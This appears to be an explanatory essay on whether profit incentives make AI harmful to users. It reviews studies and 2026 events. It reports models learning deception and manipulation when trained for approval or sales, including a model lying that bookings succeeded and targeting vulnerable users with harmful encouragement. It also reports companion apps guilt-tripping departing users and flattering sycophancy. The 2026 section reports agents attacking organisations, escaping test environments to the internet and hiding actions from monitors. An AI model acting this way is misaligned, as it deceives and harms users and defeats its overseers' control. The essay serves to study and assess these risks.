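These experiments measured intentions immediately after one conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may still apologise later. The experiments also compared two chatbots, so we can't tell from the figures whether the flattering one was worse than no advice or a loyal friend's advice. The other chatbot may account for part of the difference by making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

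### Training for sales, votes and likes

El and Zou trained models for competitive success and measured what else changed. They used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real American candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

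GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by taking on 20 characters in turn and choosing between two texts as each one. The published examples of these characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience was not representative of American shoppers.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several versions, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winner and the reasoning that led to it. The losing versions are thrown away. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the texts, which can teach it which parts of a pitch worked.

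The researchers measured success by having each trained model compete against its untrained version. A gain of 7.5 points means the trained model won 57.5 per cent of the contests. GPT-4o then checked the texts for misleading sales claims, populist language, numbers that were not in the source, and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. In the table, the first figure under "gain" is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

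| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | What GPT-4o looked for | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Added numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
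| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Added numbers | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Added numbers | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Added numbers | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

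The problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The most striking result in the paper's abstract is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which refers to Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Llama's posts also became more popular with this audience after the same training method was used, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

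The abstract also pairs some figures that should not be paired. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales and 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and its election figures come from two different models. When the model and method are the same, as with Llama trained with text feedback, the model won 5.9 percentage points more of its sales contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

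Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items per task, so the 57 per cent rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches is about five more pitches, which could easily be chance. The number of social media posts in which Qwen added numbers rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance.

The results also depend on what GPT-4o counted as a problem. The test for disinformation asked only whether a text introduced numbers that were not in the source. It would flag a true statistic that the trained model knew and miss a lie that contained no numbers. One flagged post said a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article said at least 78. Populist language was also counted, but it is common in human campaigns, and whether it is harmful is a political question. The clearest example of deception came from sales, where a trained model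 described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone although the product description did not mention silicone.

To test how much the results depended on the audience, El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more contests. Populist language rose by 19 per cent on average and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent, but added numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 per cent. The results for populism and misleading sales claims are therefore more robust than those for added numbers and unsafe encouragement.

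The researchers also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the advantage it had with the simulated audience. This supports the claim that a company could improve its sales by training a model on simulated customers, but it does not test the harm, because nobody asked whether the pitches had misled the participants. The 925 choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, so they are less independent than the paper's statistical test assumes.

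The audience could not check the model's claims, so the training did not penalise made-up details, though it did not reward dishonesty as such. A real shop would get the watch case back from some disappointed customers, and a company that trained its model on sales minus returns would be rewarding accuracy. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to punish invention. The experiment is good evidence that competition for an audience that cannot check claims can make a model less truthful, but weak evidence about how much deception this would cause in a real market.

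It also does not settle the second half of premise 2, that stronger optimisation widens the gap. If that were true, the training method that won more contests should have produced more misleading claims. Text feedback won slightly more contests on average than rejection fine-tuning, but it produced fewer misleading claims with Qwen and more with Llama.

### Learning which users to mislead

Training a chatbot for approval can harm a few users in a way that the average approval rate hides. Suppose 1,000 people, 20 of them vulnerable, ask a chatbot about returning to a bad habit. If it discourages them, 20 per cent of the vulnerable users and 80 per cent of the others approve. If it encourages them, 90 per cent of the vulnerable users and 10 per cent of the others approve. Discouraging everyone earns 788 approvals and encouraging everyone earns 116, but the chatbot earns the most, 802, by encouraging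 only the 20 vulnerable users. A company that watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 78.8 to 80.2 per cent as the chatbot learned to do this.

Williams and colleagues showed that a language model can find such a policy. They started with a version of Llama that its makers had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users who gave thumbs up or down. After each round, they trained the model to favour the kinds of responses that had earned approval over those that had not.

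When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged violence and drug use. When it acted as a booking assistant and the booking software failed, it told customers that their tickets were booked. The customers gave their ratings before they could find out that this was false, so the ratings didn't penalise it.

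The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their self-descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98 per cent sound advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. When allowed to write out its reasoning first, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

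Two remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the model learned to talk customers out of the trip instead of lying. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as before training.

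These results came from simulated users whom the researchers had designed to reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would do the same. In one task, the simulated users enjoyed a harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment did show that a model can learn to exploit a vulnerable group even if the group is small, so a company could have excellent average ratings and still have this problem.

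The finding matters for premise 2 because the harm grew as training continued. It also adds a danger under premise 3 that a feed only partly shares. A chatbot learns about its user from what she tells it in confidence, and the details that help it comfort her can also help it pick the reply she is least able to resist.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and extras, so most of them benefit from longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

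Researchers tested six popular chatbot apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now", although the paper's abstract calls these real farewells. The chatbots' replies were real, and in five of the apps 37.4 per cent of them used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too early, some pleaded that the chatbot needed the user, and some hinted at a secret or a photograph the user would miss.

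| App | Replies to a goodbye that used manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had correctly predicted that it would not manipulate users. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but does not prove that the profit motive explains why the other five apps did manipulate them. Many characters on those apps are dramatic by design, and when a jealous vampire begs the user to stay, the model may be following the style of fiction in its training data. Chai, whose researchers had described selecting replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five. The audit recorded what the apps do, but the reasons are still uncertain.

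To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Pleading, guilt and pretending to grab the person's arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell, though less effectively.

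Curiosity explained why participants stayed after the unfinished remark, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain either effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave. Engagement rose in these conversations because people were failing to do what they wanted, which is a small but unusually clear example of the gap in premise 2.

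The time involved was little more than a minute, and the participants had only just met the chatbot. A longer study could test whether a companion chatbot would have more power over someone who had used it for two years, or whether that person would have learned to ignore its pleas.

In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that measured only minutes per session would keep the tactics, but it might drop them if it counted the customers who remained after a year. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study, however, liked the AI that flattered them and wanted to return to it. Tracking longer-term commercial results could therefore lead companies to drop the clinging tactics but keep the flattery.

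### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and supplied the data. The other two had ties to a theory that the results might support. They helped write the paper that introduced gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence in small steps as AI replaces them.

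They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. If she is short of time, she might let it draft a public comment that misstates her view. Relying on AI is not in itself disempowering under this definition, just as someone who has satellite navigation is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

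Researchers cannot see a user's values in a transcript, so the team mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest. In a check against human graders, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one step of theirs on a four-step scale.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that they were the target of a government plot. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

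Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, the user had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgements.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures understate the harm, because people may not notice it or may not return to complain. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high. If the grading model wrongly flagged a false belief in one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of about 0.05 per cent. The researchers warn against treating their estimates as precise. Claude's users also differ from those of other chatbots, and a companion app might well have higher rates.

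The transcripts complicate premise 3. Most often, the user brought a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. Claude seldom invented the false belief. If a user already half believes that her colleagues are spying on her, Claude has not straightforwardly changed her mind by agreeing. But enthusiastic agreement can turn a passing suspicion into a reason to resign, where a friend might have talked her out of it.

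Users' ratings provide further evidence on premise 2. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs also scored above average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users therefore seem to rate conversations poorly when they notice a harm, but sometimes favourably when they don't, much as in the experiments on clinging and flattery.

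The comparison is observational, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and a lonely person who wants support may give generous ratings whatever the chatbot says. The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. If raw approval favours such replies and Anthropic's reward model is neutral, the company's training has removed some of the bias but does not actively protect users against it.

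Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for months, which a single release would not explain. A shift towards more personal topics does not fully explain it either, since the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have come to trust Claude with more of their troubles. Claude may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that fewer people rated conversations because of them and emotional conversations made up a larger share of the rest. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, so the trend is not evidence that commercial training is making Claude worse.

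### Benefits to users

Most of the 1.5 million conversations showed no sign of these problems. About 40 per cent were about software development, where customers can judge the product and the economic argument implies little conflict between profit and welfare.

De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. This benefit makes companion apps harder to judge, because the warmth that comforts lonely users also gives them a reason to stay when the chatbot asks them not to leave. Banning the apps would remove the comfort along with the manipulation.

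The benefit may not last. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 in which people used AI over a longer period, and neither found a clear lasting improvement in mental or social well-being. In one of them, Luettgau and others concluded that people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it. That result supports premise 3 more than premise 2, because the advice changed what people did but did not necessarily harm them.

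## Whether companies or the law correct the harm

OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. If companies always reacted that fast, premise 4 would be false and any harm from AI built for profit would be brief. But this correction was easy because users noticed the flattery at once and OpenAI lost little by going back to the previous version. The choice is harder when a harmful feature sells well and removing it would send customers to a rival.

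### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

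Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies compete with e and µ both at 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54. The chance of disaster rises to 14 per cent, and the careful company's expected payoff falls to 0.32, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions. The cuts stop when both companies are at 0.5, because a company that went lower would lose more from the added risk than it gained from the better chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better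 by changing course alone. Each company's expected payoff is then 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

For n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. The cut does damage when the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. With more rivals, a cut is therefore less likely to do damage, so each team has more reason to take risks.

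| Companies (n) | Enmity (e) | Ceiling on capability (µ) | Safety each chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 20% |

A higher ceiling spreads the companies further apart in capability, so skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-company example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each company knows only its own capability or both. AI companies publish test scores with nearly every release, so their situation is closer to the cases where capabilities are known. More rivals can reduce the risk in one case, when each company knows only its own capability and the ceiling is high. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two companies to five lowers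 the chance of disaster from 3 to about 1 per cent. Only weak companies take risks in this case, and a weak company is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes a single race with one winner. In today's market, a company that comes second can still earn tens of billions of dollars a year. That corresponds to a lower e, and in the two-company example the risk vanishes once e falls to 0.5. The model also assumes that every precaution puts a company at a disadvantage. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all. For instance, a business will not buy an agent that deletes its files. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

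Another difference makes matters worse for premise 4. A disaster in the model wipes out the winner's gains, but a company whose product slowly harms its users may keep most of its revenue. If a harmful product cost the winner of the same race only 80 per cent of its prize, each of the two companies would lower its safety to 0.25. If it cost only two thirds, both would drop precautions entirely.

### What a pledge is worth

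A company could try to escape the race by promising to be careful whatever its rivals do. If one company in the original two-company example could bind itself to full precautions, its rival would no longer need to take large risks to get ahead, and would do best with a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 12 per cent. Even the company that made the promise would see its expected payoff rise, from 0.25 to 0.33. But the rival has to believe the promise, and the company that made it would be tempted to break it later.

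In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked major companies for promises of this kind, which they called "if-then" commitments. A company specifies in advance what it will do if its AI has a particular dangerous ability. Bengio and his co-authors wanted independent experts to scrutinise these commitments and regulators to turn the best of them into rules for everyone. They regarded the promises as a temporary measure until such rules existed, because they expected competing companies to cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences.

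Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is good evidence for premise 4, since a close race is when a promise to pause matters most, and it came from a company that had made safety its reason for existing. A serious defence of the change is that a careful developer who stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful. In the two-company example, this is nearly right if the rival ignores the promise and keeps its safety at 0.5. If one company then takes full precautions, the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, while the company's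 own chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent. The value of the old pledge therefore depended largely on whether competitors would have responded to it, which can no longer be tested.

### Corporate forms and investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors capped returns, and in October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including a safety committee that can halt a model's release.

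Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for $150 billion over its departure from its original purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A large award would have shown other founders that giving up a charitable structure can be expensive.

A public benefit corporation has a duty to weigh other interests against profit, but outsiders can do little to enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting this duty, so a user harmed by a chatbot cannot sue on that ground.

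Anthropic, which has the same legal form, added further protection before it sold shares to the public. Its registration statement describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore cannot take control by buying shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

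Investors can pressure both companies even without votes, because the companies need their money and pay staff partly in shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, 2026, and its market value reached about $2 trillion that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. The money makes that promise easier to keep than it was in February, but the promise sets no standard for how confident Anthropic must be.

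OpenAI is in a weaker position. World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report, says OpenAI has had difficulty raising $20 billion, even after cutting its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was about $13.5 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's. An investor in both companies said OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale.

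On December 3, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business measure. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, it replaces weekly active users as the top measure; ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion of them. The new target, "time-discounted revenue", gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Brockman also told employees to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission and promised to keep safety and security part of everything the company does. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish account of a Bloomberg report, adds that he wanted most projects to aim for results in about six months.

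The memo is unusually direct evidence for premise 1, although it concerns business decisions and does not show that OpenAI trains its models on revenue. It could lead to benefits or harms for users. OpenAI now has less reason to prolong the sessions of people who will never pay, and more reason to please subscribers and businesses, who can cancel. It also has more reason to sell advertisements to everyone else. OpenAI is likely to give little weight to a harm that takes two years to appear if a project has only six months to show results.

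### The pauses of 2026

Some companies stopped profitable or promising work in 2026. OpenAI announced a slowdown on August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave two reasons. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules class as critical. The company paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Brockman said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

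In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes its new approach, which cuts training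 off from the internet and protects it with several layers of defence.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

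OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest evidence of restraint in the period, because OpenAI acted on its own tests, before any customer had used the model and while Anthropic was pulling ahead in sales.

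The other stoppages mostly followed incidents that had already become public or had involved other people's computers. They were also short. A stoppage of two weeks or 11 days is a setback for a company, but does not force it to give up its competitive position. OpenAI's response to the early evidence about Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted before the danger had caused harm. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how it would have acted without that scrutiny.

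All these pauses concerned AI that had escaped, or might escape, its developer's control, which is a failure of direct alignment. Such failures embarrass a company, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers. A companion app that pleads with users to stay does its owner none of this damage, at least in the short run. The pauses are therefore fairly good evidence that companies will act on a visible failure of control, but weak evidence that they will correct a profitable product that does what they want.

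In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

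Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. He also reports that the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The two companies in the race model would take the same position, because each would lose by restraining itself while the other did not, even though each would be twice as well off if both took full precautions. So even a sincere call for everyone to slow down may change nothing until somebody can check compliance. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to do this, as long as they share information about precautions and not about how far ahead each company is.

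Altman has also called for shared safety standards. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that Altman had ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 because of the work needed on safety and alignment. World Journal's account of OpenAI's finances suggests a less flattering reason for the delay, which now runs until the first half of 2027. The two reasons are compatible, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

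### Laws and the accord

The law can change how companies compete, because a rule that binds every company removes the advantage of ignoring it. Several such rules now exist.

| Measure | Incentive it changes | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025 | Makes harmful manipulation costly | Fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
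| EU duties for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Makes it costly to release the most powerful models without testing them and managing their risks | The European Commission can impose fines, but only since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Makes it costly to hide serious incidents or break published safety plans | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
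| California's companion chatbot law, since January 2026 | Makes it costly to ignore users' suicidal thoughts or conceal that a companion is software | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy, since August 2025 | Removes the income from selling a chatbot as a therapist | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Puts a company's reputation at stake if it neglects its own controls | None |

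By early 2026, no authority had announced a major penalty under the European ban or the three state laws. As of December, the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

The European ban comes closest to the concern behind premises 2 and 3. It covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, whether or not the distortion is intended. But the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that begs someone to stay and keeps them for another minute would probably fall outside the ban, even if it did this to millions of people every night.

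Even a large maximum fine may not deter a company that doubts it will have to pay. A company with a turnover of €10 billion, for example, would face a maximum fine of €700 million. If a manipulative feature earned it an extra €200 million, the feature would still be profitable, on average, if the chance of that fine were below about 29 per cent. Regulators can raise the chance of a fine by inspecting products and collecting complaints, so their budgets matter as much as the size of the penalty.

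*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose, explains that two of the laws require companies to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office, and developers of frontier AI in California must report to a state agency. The Californian reports are not public. A duty to report helps when a company knows about a harm and would rather not disclose it, but it does little about gradual effects such as sycophancy, which do not happen on a particular day and which engineers may not have measured. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

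California's companion chatbot law addresses engagement more directly. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. A teenager who starts chatting at 11 p.m. could go until 2 a.m. without a reminder. Illinois's law is stricter but narrower. It bars AI from providing therapy but lets licensed professionals use it for supporting tasks. A company whose chatbot comforts users can respond by describing it as a friend rather than a therapist.

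The White House accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it risks only bad publicity. It may still give customers and insurers a shared standard to ask about, but it does not solve the problem in the race model, where a company gains by breaking a promise that its rivals keep.

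Governments could do much more. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches specified capabilities, auditors with full access from the start of development, and a duty on developers to prove that the risk is acceptable. They compare such proofs to the safety cases that aviation companies and medical device manufacturers prepare. The design of each rule matters. The charge on computing capacity, for example, helped in one of Pinter's sectors and did harm in the other. None of these proposals would work if the companies had enough influence to write the rules.

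### What court cases can change

Bengio and colleagues also want developers to be liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Liability would change the payoffs in the race. In the version where a harmful product cost the winner 80 per cent of its prize, each company chose a safety level of 0.25. If the winner instead had to pay damages of twice the prize, neither company would cut its precautions at all. Damages of that size would work only if they were nearly certain. If only half of the victims could prove their case, each award would have to be twice as large.

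Section 230, an American law, has long protected social media platforms from most claims about what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over the design of the products, including autoplay and endless feeds. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman a total of $6 million for harm to her mental health. Both companies disputed the verdict.

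Meta alone earns more than that every half hour, so a single award gives it little reason to redesign Instagram. But thousands of people, school districts and states have brought similar claims. If 3,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion, enough to make a less compelling feed the cheaper choice. Appeals could take years, however, and the features at issue have been in use for more than a decade, so even if every plaintiff won, a generation of users would have been exposed to them before any correction.

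Chatbot cases have moved faster. In 2024, a mother sued Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. That November, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026, it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several families. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

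The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of these changes, since journalists and politicians were also applying pressure. The changes show that outside pressure can lead a company to give up a whole group of its users within about a year of a lawsuit. They also support premise 4 to some extent, because they came only after families had lost children. A court can connect a death to a chatbot's transcript, but few lawyers would take the case of someone like the retired man, who feels well served and has no loss that a court could value in money.

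Moran reports a more ambitious suit by a coalition of advocacy groups, which accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If it succeeded, companies could have to pay for creating a danger even before it caused any damage. Courts usually require an injury, so the case will be difficult to win.

Companies already take liability seriously enough to warn investors about it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic listed suits over harm caused by its models among its risks. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives each company a reason to want its rivals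 to be careful, but it also means that a careless company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry.

### What large companies disclose

A company can only correct a harm it recognises. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including every annual report, for acknowledgement of any of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent.

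These figures count public statements, so they don't show what share of companies do nothing about AI risk. A company that mentioned discrimination by AI once in an annual report would count as acknowledging a risk even if it did nothing about it, while one that managed its risks well but didn't mention them would not. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk, slightly more than the 68 that named any of the 24 risks. The companies rarely explained which risk a measure was for, so outsiders could not judge whether it was adequate.

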